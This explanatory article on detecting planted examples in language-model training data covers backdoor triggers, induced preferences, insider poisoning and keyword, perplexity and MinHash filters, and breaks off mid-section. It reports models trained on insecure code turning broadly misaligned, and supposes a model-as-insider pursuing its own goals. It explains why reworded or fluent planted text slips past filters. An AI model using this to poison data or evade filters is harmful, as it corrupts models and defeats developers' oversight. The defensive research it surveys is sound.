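# Filtering planted examples out of AI training data: what filters catch, what behaviour shift remains, and what filtering costs

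## Planted training data and how a filter is judged

Data poisoning means adding text to a machine-learning model's training data to change the trained model's behaviour in a particular way. A poisoned language model might recommend one company's products, praise one government, or misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Each text added for this purpose is a planted example, and the change in behaviour it is meant to cause is the intended shift. The most direct defence is a filter, which the developer uses to search the data for planted examples and remove them before training.

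Filtering out planted examples before training can save money. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open language models built by the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer who discovers the behaviour shift only by testing the finished model has already paid for the training. But a filter can fail by leaving in enough planted examples for the shift to appear anyway, or by removing so much sound text that the model gets worse at its ordinary work.

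### Where training data come from, and who could plant some

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, most of it from the public web, and adjusts the model until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. Olmo 3 is a useful example because the Allen Institute published the data for every stage, which most commercial labs do not do. Its pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and encyclopaedia articles. A shorter stage, midtraining, then added 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. The midtraining mix alone holds 236 million documents.

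A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer requests. Later training stages, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for non-specialists, teach it to do so. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The Olmo 3 recipe, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, uses 2.1 million such examples, about 302,000 of them from WildChat, an outside collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. Reinforcement learning comes next. In its best-known form, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers (150,000 pairs in the Olmo 3 recipe). Others use a program to check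 the answer or another language model to grade it.

Pretraining gives outsiders their best chance to plant training data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that such models learn from personal websites and blog posts, so anything a person publishes online may end up in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour, so quantity is not much of an obstacle. Anthropic thinks it is harder for an outsider to get particular pages into the dataset.

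Much fine-tuning data comes from contractors and the makers of public datasets. Souly and colleagues say an adversary might be able to infiltrate a contractor, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with the web.

People inside the lab could also plant examples. In *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues assume an employee who can edit the datasets, or the instructions of a grading model during reinforcement learning, and who knows which defences the lab runs. The insider could also be a model that pursues its own goals, if the lab has it write or grade training data, and labs do use models for this. About 58% of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, including reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. A model may also pass on a preference that a person gave it. In *Phantom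 Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model with an induced fondness for the United Kingdom write short answers to everyday prompts, and other models trained on those answers picked up the fondness.

How much a filter can do depends partly on which of these people planted the examples. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the planted text before the defender inspects the dataset. That argument is convincing for a stranger with a blog, but weaker for an insider who knows the lab's filter and can prepare for it. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that companies guard against insiders by restricting knowledge of the filtering algorithm among their staff. It also suggests keeping a tamper-proof record of all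 training data, so that nobody can add examples that never passed through the filter.

### What the planted examples are for

The simplest intended shift is always on, meaning it appears on ordinary prompts. In *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues tried to give a model a preference for turkeys, so that it would answer "turkey" when asked about its favourite animal. A commercial or political version would use a brand or a party instead.

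A backdoor stays hidden until a chosen phrase or cue, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Souly and colleagues built a harmless one that switches the model's output from English to German. Without the trigger the model keeps writing in English, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably notice nothing wrong. Preferences can also depend on a trigger, and *Phantom Transfer* includes some that appear only after a password. The Forethought note rates password-triggered loyalties as very hard to catch by auditing the finished model, so catching them depends more on checking the training data.

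In broad misalignment from narrow data, the training examples all concern one small topic, but the model's behaviour changes far outside it. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a harmless case, in which fine-tuning on a small set of old bird names pushed a model towards a nineteenth-century worldview. *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov and colleagues, recounts a worrying one from Betley and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on examples of insecure computer code became misaligned in general and acted against people's interests on matters unrelated to code. A filter that searches for signs of the intended shift will find little evidence of it in data like the bird names.

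### Planted data, bad data and text in the prompt

Noise, errors and prejudice get into every large dataset unintentionally, and they too change how a model behaves. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, treat the resulting false answers as mainly a reliability problem and use "poisoning" only for cases with an attacker. The distinction matters for filtering. Developers already use rules to remove bad documents. The Olmo team, for example, cut its collection of scientific PDFs from 148 million documents to 108 million in one round of cleaning, partly by dropping files that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. A planted document written in tidy, relevant prose would pass all such rules.

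People also use "poisoning" for cases where a text reaches a model only at the moment of use. A journalist whose account appears in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* spent twenty minutes writing a web page with a made-up ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's, were repeating the ranking. Despite the title, training data probably had nothing to do with it. Olmo 3's pretraining took about 47 days, and a day is far too short for a page to go through training and reach a public product. The chatbots almost certainly fetched the page by web search and had its text in their prompt, so filtering the training data would have made no difference.

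Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, targets AI training data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. The organisers write that they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", so the intended shift is a model that works worse, without favouring a brand or responding to a trigger. Li and colleagues count such attacks as poisoning, alongside backdoors, but a developer could treat the campaign's output much like any other bad code. Landymore left open how many sites would join and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.

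On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that attacks on the supply chain for post-training (everything after pretraining) can hijack coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. Poisoned datasets can lead to remote code execution, where an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine. The researchers also warned about poisoned checkpoints, the saved copies of a model that developers share and build on. A developer who starts from someone else's checkpoint inherits the effects of its earlier training, and a filter on the new data will not detect them.

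### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the intended shift. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues measured a preference by giving the model fifty variants of "Name your favourite ..." and counting how often it named the target. Each answer changes the rate by two percentage points, so a small difference between two filters may be due to chance. They also kept a looser count that included answers closely related to the target, such as "Christianity" when the target was Catholicism. Finally, they asked for the model's least favourite thing, to check whether it had learned to prefer the target or just to name it in reply to any question.

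The rate means little without a comparison. In *Insider Training*, the model chose the target in roughly 20% of head-to-head questions before poisoning, so a rate of 40% afterwards is a shift of about 20 points. The best comparison is a model trained on clean data of the same kind. *Phantom Transfer* had the model that wrote the poisoned data answer the same prompts without the induced preference, and models trained on those answers scored near zero. Testing a backdoor requires prompts with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured how often the model switched to German after the trigger, how often it stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a phrase that resembled the trigger.

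Other measures describe the filter itself:

- The true positive rate is the share of planted examples that the filter removes.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it removes.
- Precision is the share of the removed items that were in fact planted.

Researchers can compute these only because they planted the examples and know which ones they are. A developer filtering a real dataset knows only how many items were removed. In some experiments every example is planted, so there is no false positive rate to report. Some researchers also give the filter a description of the intended behaviour shift and of how the data was produced, which hardly any real defender would have. They call such a filter an oracle, though "informed filter" is plainer. If an informed filter fails, an ordinary one of the same design is unlikely to do better.

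Removing training data can change a model even when the examples are chosen at random, so a careful experiment includes a random-removal control. In both *Insider Training* and *Phantom Transfer*, the researchers delete a random tenth of the examples for this control. Random removal takes planted and clean examples at about the same rate, so a filter has picked out planted examples only to the extent that its true positive rate (the share of planted examples it removes) exceeds its false positive rate (the share of clean examples it removes).

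One of the reinforcement-learning experiments in *Insider Training* shows how filter results can mislead without a random-removal control. A quarter of the prompts were planted, with the United Kingdom as the target, and with no filter the trained model preferred it in over 40% of comparisons. That figure was 31% after a filter that flags words of unusual frequency, the same as after random removal, and 37% after a filter based on similarity of meaning. It was lowest, at 14%, after a language model read the data and removed suspicious examples. This was below the unpoisoned model's 20%, yet the language model had removed only 7% of the planted examples, the same share as the random control. Draganov and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out chance in the reinforcement learning as the cause of the drops. That seems right, since removing so few planted examples is a poor explanation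 for so large a fall.

### Why scarcity ruins precision

Respectable rates can go with terrible precision if planted items are rare. Write T for the true positive rate, F for the false positive rate and p for the share of the dataset that is planted. Then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

A filter's precision, the share of removed items that are planted, depends on how rare planted items are in the data. Suppose a filter catches 90% of planted items and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On 100 million web documents, 250 of them planted, it removes 225 planted documents and about a million clean ones, a precision of 0.02%. On 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 500 of them planted, the same filter removes 450 planted examples and 95 clean ones, a precision of 83%. Precision can be low on fine-tuning data too. If the 500 planted examples were in a set as large as Olmo 3's 2.1 million examples, the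 filter would remove about 21,000 clean examples along with the 450 planted ones, and precision would fall to about 2%.

The filter in the example wrongly removes one in every 100 clean documents. For half of the web documents it removes to be planted, that rate would have to fall to one in 444,000.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them all would remove 1% of the corpus, which may be acceptable. If people read them first, they would go through more than 4,400 documents for each planted one they found. The filter can't be used to tell whether anyone has planted documents, because it would flag about a million either way. In every case, the 25 planted documents that the filter misses stay in the corpus.

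The same dependence appears in tests of whether a particular document was in a model's training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) catches 3.8% of the training documents. Its precision is 79% when half of the candidates come from the training data and 17% when one in twenty does. At one in five hundred, the formula above gives a precision below 1%.

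Detectors of planted text can also do badly where planted examples are fairly common. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a test with 100 planted examples among 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. They set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the data, about the share that was planted, which a real developer would not know. The best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) was 0.378 out of a possible 1, and the detector that achieved it missed most of the planted examples.

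If nobody has planted anything, p is zero and every removal is a mistake. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images, still removed examples when it was tested on several clean collections. Its selection rules do not reliably leave clean data intact, so a removal alone is not evidence of an attack.

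## Keyword lists, word frequencies and perplexity

The simplest filters check an example's words and ignore its meaning. A keyword list removes examples that match a preset pattern, such as a company's name. A word-frequency filter removes examples containing a word that is far more common in the suspected data than in data the developer trusts. A perplexity filter removes text that a language model assigns a low probability. Matching and counting words takes very little compute, and a small, old language model such as GPT-2 is enough to compute perplexity.

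### Keyword lists

For *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues wrote roughly 100 search patterns for each target of an induced preference. The patterns for the United Kingdom include "British", "Parliament" and "sterling", so they cover indirect references as well as the country's name. A pattern for "uk" must match only the whole word, or it will also remove every text about Ukraine.

A keyword list also removes clean examples on the same topic, and it removes more of them when the topic is common. In *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues found that 2.2% of the examples in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, mention the United Kingdom, while 0.1% mention turkeys. A list that caught every mention would delete more than 1,100 clean examples to protect against a preference for the United Kingdom, but only about 50 to protect against a preference for turkeys.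 A developer can reduce this loss by using the list only to select examples for a closer check.

The bigger problem is that the defender has to know what to put on the list. A lab that suspects a preference for the United Kingdom can list "sterling", but it can't write a useful list without knowing the target or, for a backdoor, the trigger. Even a good list for the right target can fail. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues ran their patterns over the planted data themselves and deleted every match, so a defender using the same patterns would have found nothing to remove. They also deleted any example that a language model rated as favourable to the target. Across 32 training runs on the remaining data, the models still named the target in 51% of their answers on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data.

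### Word frequencies

A word-frequency filter does not require the defender to guess the target. It compares the suspected data with a reference dataset, which the developer believes to be clean, and gives each word a score:

ratio(w) = f(w, suspected) / (f(w, reference) + 1/N)

Here f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset, and N is the size of the reference dataset. The 1/N term prevents division by zero when a word never occurs in the reference. If N is measured in words, adding 1/N has the same effect as one extra occurrence of the word in the reference.

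Suppose both datasets contain a million words. A made-up trigger that occurs 500 times in the suspected data and never in the reference has a ratio of 500. The word "recipe", which occurs 40 times in the suspected data and 19 times in the reference, has a ratio of 2. A strange word that occurs once in the suspected data and never in the reference has a ratio of 1, about the same as "the". The filter therefore flags words that are unexpectedly frequent, but not words that are merely rare.

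The developer then needs a threshold above which a word counts as suspicious. Any two clean datasets differ in vocabulary, so many harmless words have ratios above 1. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold with two clean, public sets of instructions, using Alpaca as the reference and Dolly as the comparison. They computed the ratios for Dolly against Alpaca, raised the threshold in steps of 10%, and kept the lowest one at which no more than 5% of Dolly's examples contained a suspicious word. The filter then removes every example in the suspected data that contains a word above the threshold. The 5% limit holds only for Dolly, and the filter can remove a larger share of clean data with a different vocabulary.

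### Why the filter caught Hitler but missed the dishes

To check that their filters worked, Draganov and colleagues first ran them on planted data from earlier research. The easiest case was a backdoor dataset whose planted examples contain the odd string "BadMagick". The word-frequency filter removed 100% of the planted examples and no clean ones, without being given the trigger. The string recurred throughout the planted examples but was missing from the reference, so its ratio was very high.

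The other two datasets came from Betley and colleagues' work on how training on a narrow topic can change a model broadly. One contains facts about Hitler, which lead a model trained on them to take on Hitler's persona, and the other concerns Israeli dishes. For these, Draganov and colleagues used an informed version of the filter, which compared word frequencies with those in the clean part of the same dataset. Apart from chance variation, only the planted examples could make a word's frequency differ. The informed filter removed 100% of the Hitler examples and again no clean ones. It removed no examples, planted or clean, from the dishes dataset.

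The way the planted examples were marked probably explains these results. Draganov and colleagues made the clean references by removing the planted examples with "rules like answer tags and dates". The tags probably belong to the Hitler data and the dates to the dishes. A tag is the same string each time, so its count grows with every planted example. Dates and dish names vary, so no single word was frequent enough to reveal the planted dishes examples. A dish that occurs three times in the suspected data and never in a reference of equal size has a ratio of only 3. The topic itself was easy to recognise, since a language model given a description of the attack removed every planted dishes example and no clean ones.

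Word filters work when the planted examples share unusual words that the defender can either name in advance or find by counting. Counting also requires the shared word to be frequent enough to stand out, which is a problem in pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If each contained the trigger once, in a corpus of 100 billion words, the trigger's ratio against a reference of one billion words could not exceed 2.5, and a threshold that low would also flag many ordinary words. A reference as large as the corpus would raise the ratio to 250, but the developer would then need 100 billion words of text already known to be clean. The perfect score on "BadMagick" is therefore little evidence that counting would catch a trigger this rare.

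The answers in *Phantom Transfer* were short and ordinary, so the filter had almost nothing to count. The ordinary version removed between 4.1% and 5.1% of the planted examples, depending on the target, and 3.6% of a clean dataset of the same kind. Using that clean dataset as the reference raised the share caught by at most 0.3 percentage points. The examples removed from the data favouring Catholicism show why, since many contained computer code and others had the headings "Pros" and "Cons" in bold type. The filter splits text at spaces, so it counts a heading with its formatting marks as a word of its own. The unusual formatting in these examples probably had nothing to do with Catholicism.

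### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads from left to right and gives each word (strictly, each token) a probability based on the words before it. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Filters treat high perplexity as suspicious, usually on the reasoning that it indicates poor text, which is more likely to be planted. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives this reasoning for documents that a model fetches while answering.

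*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "I really love cf this 3D movie", where "cf" is a backdoor trigger from early research. Suppose the probabilities of the six ordinary words multiply to one in a million, so the perplexity without the trigger is 10. If "cf" has a probability of one in 100,000 and the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 10⁻¹¹ over seven words, and the perplexity rises to about 37.

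In a longer text, the same word has little effect on the average. Adding it to a 500-word document with a perplexity of 20 raises the perplexity only to about 20.3, which no sensible threshold would catch.

Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring words separately. Their method, ONION, published in its final form in 2021, deletes one word at a time and measures how far the perplexity falls. In the example above, deleting "cf" lowers it by 27 points. ONION then removes the words with the highest scores and keeps the rest of the text. Qi and colleagues designed it mainly to clean inputs to a finished model, but they also tried it on training data, using BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify movie reviews. Cleaning the training data lowered the attack success rate by 87 percentage points, from 100%, when the trigger was a rare word, and by 77 points, from 93%, when it was a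 common word. ONION can catch a common word that a word-frequency filter might miss, because the word is out of place.

When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, the attack success rate fell by only 3 points. The words in a sentence predict one another, so few of them stand out, and Qi and colleagues explain that the words left behind can still serve as a trigger. Discarding the whole example would remove those words too, but only if the filter had flagged it.

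Filters that score whole texts do much worse even on rare words. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 445 movie reviews through a series of filters, with and without a rare-word trigger. The trigger lowered the share of reviews that passed by 3.4 percentage points, entirely because of the perplexity filter. They also rebuilt three published pipelines for cleaning pretraining text, none of which includes a perplexity filter, and the trigger made no difference in those.

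### Garbled planted text

Perplexity should work best on text that is nonsense from start to finish. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) produced such text in *Winter Soldier* so that the owner of a dataset could tell whether someone had trained a model on it. The owner plants texts that teach the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though the secret sequence itself is absent from the training data. Planting less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough. A computer search chose the words for their effect on training, without requiring them to make sense. One sample contains "earlier Lawrence, Grace. decades by published Hop Walter".

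Bouaziz and colleagues tested a quality classifier and a perplexity filter on these texts. The classifier, made by NVIDIA, rated every planted text as low quality. Under a Llama language model, the texts had an average perplexity of 8.6, with a spread of 1.3 and a minimum of 6.2. The researchers concluded that a developer could use either filter to remove the planted texts. They had not tried to hide the texts, and they expect that further work could make such texts harder to spot.

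The classifier's true positive rate of 100% is convincing, but without a false positive rate we can't tell how much clean text it would also remove. That loss may matter little to a developer who already discards low-quality web pages, since that filtering would remove the planted texts too.

The perplexity result is much weaker. Bouaziz and colleagues gave no figure for clean text, and 8.6 is not high in itself. It would mean that the Llama model's uncertainty at each step was equivalent to a choice among fewer than nine equally likely tokens, which is hard to reconcile with text as garbled as the sample. They may have reported the average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The perplexity would then be about 5,400, and a filter would easily catch the texts. If 8.6 is the perplexity itself, a filter that removes high-perplexity text would probably have missed them.

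### Fluent planted text

Most of the planted text measured in more recent research is easier to predict than the clean text around it. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) considers a data vendor who slips biased answers into instruction data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers backdoors in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and in the training data that people offer for improving scores on them. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. The table gives averages for the biased answers and medians for the rest. Different language models did the scoring, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

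| Planted text | Source | Perplexity of planted text | Perplexity of clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 20.7 | 24.7 |
| Tweets (TweetEval) | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 59.0 | 233.1 |
| Requests that models may wrongly refuse (FalseReject) | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 34.8 | 92.4 |
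| Poison Fountain text | Zhang and colleagues | 31 | 42 |

In all these cases, a filter that removes the least predictable text will remove clean examples first. In the benchmark experiments, a threshold that wrongly removed at most 5% of the clean examples caught 2.8% of the planted exam questions and none of the planted tweets or requests. It would also be hard to set one threshold for a mixed dataset. GPT-2 gave clean tweets a perplexity more than nine times that of clean exam questions, so a threshold that suited the questions would remove most of the tweets.

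Reversing the filter to remove the most predictable text would have worked well on the tweets and the requests, where the chance that a planted example had a higher perplexity than a clean one was only about 10% and 8% respectively. It would have helped little on the exam questions, where the chance was 41%, close to the 50% expected from a random ranking.

A developer would also have to know beforehand whether a perplexity filter should remove predictable or unpredictable text. Language models write by choosing probable words, so text written by one model tends to look predictable to another, whether or not anybody planted it. In a mix as heavily synthetic as Olmo 3's midtraining data, a filter against predictable text could remove much of what the developer deliberately included.

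Poison Fountain is the best test so far on planted material from outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues had three people check a sample by hand, who found false facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in about 70% of the text documents and 67% of the code documents. But the code passed a published cleaning pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the documents that passed, 65% were faulty.

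One pipeline let through 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, another 13.0% and a third 0.1%. Most of the removals came from one rule, which requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter. The planted text resembles technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. The pipelines therefore caught the planted text because of its format, and that rule would not have removed falsehoods written in fluent, ordinary prose.

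Quality classifiers, which had worked on the garbled texts, also failed on Poison Fountain's. One that rates the educational value of web pages gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave to FineWeb, a widely used collection of cleaned web text. Another would have kept 42.6% of the planted text but only 11.2% of the real English pages from an unfiltered web crawl. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking facts and program behaviour directly, and excluding web addresses publicly identified as sources of such text. Excluding addresses works however well the text is written, but it misses sources that nobody has identified.

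## Repetition and near-duplicate detection

Planting a behaviour in a model usually takes many documents, about 250 in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. If those documents resemble one another, a developer can find them by comparing texts, even if each one is fluent. Most developers already compare texts when they clean web data, though for other reasons.

Repetition filters and deduplication are easy to confuse. A repetition filter searches a single document for lines or phrases that recur, while deduplication compares documents and removes surplus copies. A repetition filter therefore catches a slogan repeated fifty times on one page, but not fifty pages that each contain it once. Deduplication removes the surplus pages only if they are also alike in other respects.

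### Repetition inside one document

The usual rules go back to Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. Each rule measures how much of a document is repeated and removes the whole document if the share is above a limit. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-generated text, lists the limits used in a relaxed version of the filter for Dolma, the Allen Institute's collection of pretraining data.

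| Share of the document | Limit |
|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 30% |
| Characters in duplicated lines | 30% |
| Characters in the most common two-word sequence | 20% |
| Characters in the most common three-word sequence | 18% |
| Characters in the most common four-word sequence | 16% |
| Characters in repeated five-word sequences | 15% |
| Characters in repeated ten-word sequences | 10% |

For sequences of six to nine words, the limit falls by one percentage point with each extra word. If a 200-word page repeats a ten-word slogan five times, the slogan makes up about a quarter of the page. This is well above the 10% limit, so the filter removes the page.

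These limits suit English. For *FineWeb2*, a web collection that covers more than 1,000 languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) set separate limits for each language. For example, if the English limit is two standard deviations above the English average, the Turkish limit is two standard deviations above the Turkish average.

A developer can also train a detector for repetition. The AI company Reflection trained one for Beam, its first model with downloadable weights, because the software that transcribed its PDFs sometimes got stuck in a loop on blank or unclear pages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the detector caught 92% of the pages with such loops and 99.3% of the severe cases, and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. These error rates are excellent, but they apply to accidental loops. The short, ordinary answers that carried a preference in *Phantom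 Transfer* would probably pass every rule in the table.

### Exact copies

A program finds exact copies by computing a hash of each document, which is a short code calculated from the text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never share one. The program keeps the first document with each hash and drops any later ones.

A single extra space changes the hash, so developers often tidy the text first. The pipeline in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali text, converts all letters to lower case and reduces repeated spaces to one before hashing. This removed 13.8% of 1.37 million documents. The share of duplicates is much higher in a raw web crawl, because crawlers visit the same pages repeatedly. Ettinger and colleagues removed 67% of the web documents that had passed Olmo 3's earlier filters, reducing the pool from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion.

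### Near-copies and MinHash

Two web pages can carry the same article under different headers, so their hashes will differ. Finding such duplicates requires comparing the texts themselves, but 12.8 billion documents form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, too many to check. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, finds the pairs worth checking.

The program first splits each document into overlapping word sequences, commonly five words long. "The ferry leaves the harbour at nine every morning" contains five of them, and the first two are "the ferry leaves the harbour" and "ferry leaves the harbour at". If another document has the same sentence with "ten" in place of "nine", three of the five sequences are different.

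The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The ferry sentences share two sequences out of eight, so their similarity is 0.25. A single change lowers the similarity much less in a longer text. Two 300-word documents that differ in one word near the middle have a similarity of about 0.97. For documents of equal length, a similarity of 0.8 means they share about 89% of their sequences.

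The program then gives each document a signature, a short list of numbers that stands in for the full set of sequences. It applies a hash function to every sequence in the document and keeps the smallest result. Across two documents, every distinct sequence has the same chance of producing the smallest result, and the documents get the same number only if the sequence that produces it occurs in both. The chance that their numbers match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions, so each signature has 112 numbers.

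Finally, the program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. The program can find such pairs by grouping documents with identical bands, without going through all the pairs. For two documents of similarity s:

- The chance that they agree on a whole band is s^r.
- The chance that they differ somewhere in that band is 1 − s^r.
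- The chance that they differ in every band is (1 − s^r)^b.
- The chance that they become a candidate pair is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Penedo and colleagues use 14 bands of 8. At a similarity of 0.8, s^r is about 0.168, and 0.832 to the fourteenth power is about 0.076, so the program picks out the pair with a chance of about 92%. The same calculation for other similarities gives:

| Similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
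|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

The number of bands and the number of values in each determine the similarity at which the chance of a match rises. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, a collection of 24 trillion tokens, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) used 14 bands of 9 values, which lowers the chance to 87% at a similarity of 0.8 and to 44% at 0.7.

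Some developers then check the candidates more closely. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) keep a candidate pair only if its estimated similarity is at least 0.8. They then join the pairs into clusters, so if document A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C are less alike. From each cluster they keep the document that the program processed first. Ettinger and colleagues compute the actual Jaccard similarity of the documents in each cluster and keep the most recently crawled one. This step reduced their pool from 12.8 billion documents to 9.8 billion.

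### Two campaigns of 250 documents

Suppose one person posts the same text on 250 websites, and another posts 250 documents that make the same claim in different words. Exact hashing reduces the identical copies to one document but keeps all 250 reworded ones. If each website adds its own header to the copied text, the hashes differ, but most five-word sequences stay the same, so MinHash should still leave only one copy.

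The reworded documents share a topic and perhaps a name, but very few five-word sequences. Even if every pair had a similarity of 0.1, the program would have about a one in seven million chance of picking out any given pair. There are only 31,125 pairs, so all 250 documents stay in the data.

A campaign built on a template falls between these cases. If every two documents had a similarity of 0.5, each document would form candidate pairs with about 13 of the other 249 on average. A pipeline that removes documents based only on a matching band could delete many of them. If it also required a similarity of at least 0.8, it would keep them all, along with any clean documents that had matched by chance.

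Deduplication reduces a cluster of near-copies to one document only within the set it searches. Ettinger and colleagues split their pool into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. If 250 near-copies were spread randomly across those parts, about 32 would remain, one in each part. Hojel and colleagues removed exact copies across all 101 of their web snapshots but ran MinHash only within each snapshot, so one near-copy could remain in every snapshot that contained any.

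Developers sometimes put copies back after deduplication. Penedo and colleagues record the size of each cluster and repeat some surviving documents up to ten times, because moderately duplicated pages tended to be higher quality in their data. They also describe an earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues (2024), which repeats a document eight times if it had between 101 and 1,000 duplicates. Under that scheme, the copied campaign would be reduced from 250 documents to one, which would then be repeated eight times. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, also gives more weight to documents from larger clusters, but caps the weight for very large ones, which are often spam or boilerplate.

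Alrashed and Orabona treat duplication across datasets as a sign of quality. They keep only the texts that occur in at least two of several public datasets, reasoning that separate teams have each found those texts worth keeping. This works as a filter for ordinary quality. On Arabic, a model trained on the smaller set scored 0.161 on average, compared with 0.154 for the best single dataset. But these datasets come largely from the same pool of web pages, and a planted page that passes one team's filters may well pass another's, so a text's presence in several datasets is weak evidence that it is honest.

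Which copy deduplication keeps can matter as much as how many it keeps. If someone copies a genuine page and changes one fact, the two pages are near-duplicates, and deduplication will usually delete one of them. Keeping the most recent version would favour the altered page, while keeping the version from the source the developer trusts more would favour the original, provided the developer has judged the sources well.

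### Why one copy is enough for the usual purpose

Developers remove duplicates to avoid paying to train on the same text again and to stop models from memorising it. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier research, including Lee and colleagues (2022), who showed that removing repeated passages cuts word-for-word memorisation by a factor of about ten. It also cites research from 2024 in which near-copies added to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies.

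Keeping one copy makes sense for these purposes, since the developer wants the model to learn from the text without reciting it. With planted text, the developer wants to remove the message entirely, but one copy stays in the data. How much that matters depends on the intended shift. Souly and colleagues used about 250 documents to create their backdoors, far more than the single copy that remains, so deduplication should be a good defence against a backdoor campaign that relies on copying. It also requires no extra work, because the developer already runs the filter.

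Deduplication is less useful for alerting developers to planted text. A developer could use the cluster sizes to look for texts that appear on hundreds of unrelated websites, but two-thirds of the documents in Olmo 3's pool were surplus exact copies, so a cluster of 250 would hardly stand out among the licences, press releases and quoted articles.

The reworded campaign is the harder problem, and it may get worse as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) presents evidence that texts with the same meaning but different wording push a more capable model's training in the same direction, much as exact copies would. Training such a model on 250 reworded documents may therefore amount to repeating one message 250 times, yet MinHash treats the documents as unrelated.

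### Planted text before and after deduplication

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 have put planted text through deduplication and measured what was left. The most detailed is *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which uses harmless text meant to help authors prove that a developer trained a model on their work. The researchers planted three kinds of text in 10 million tokens of Dolma and tried two common filters.

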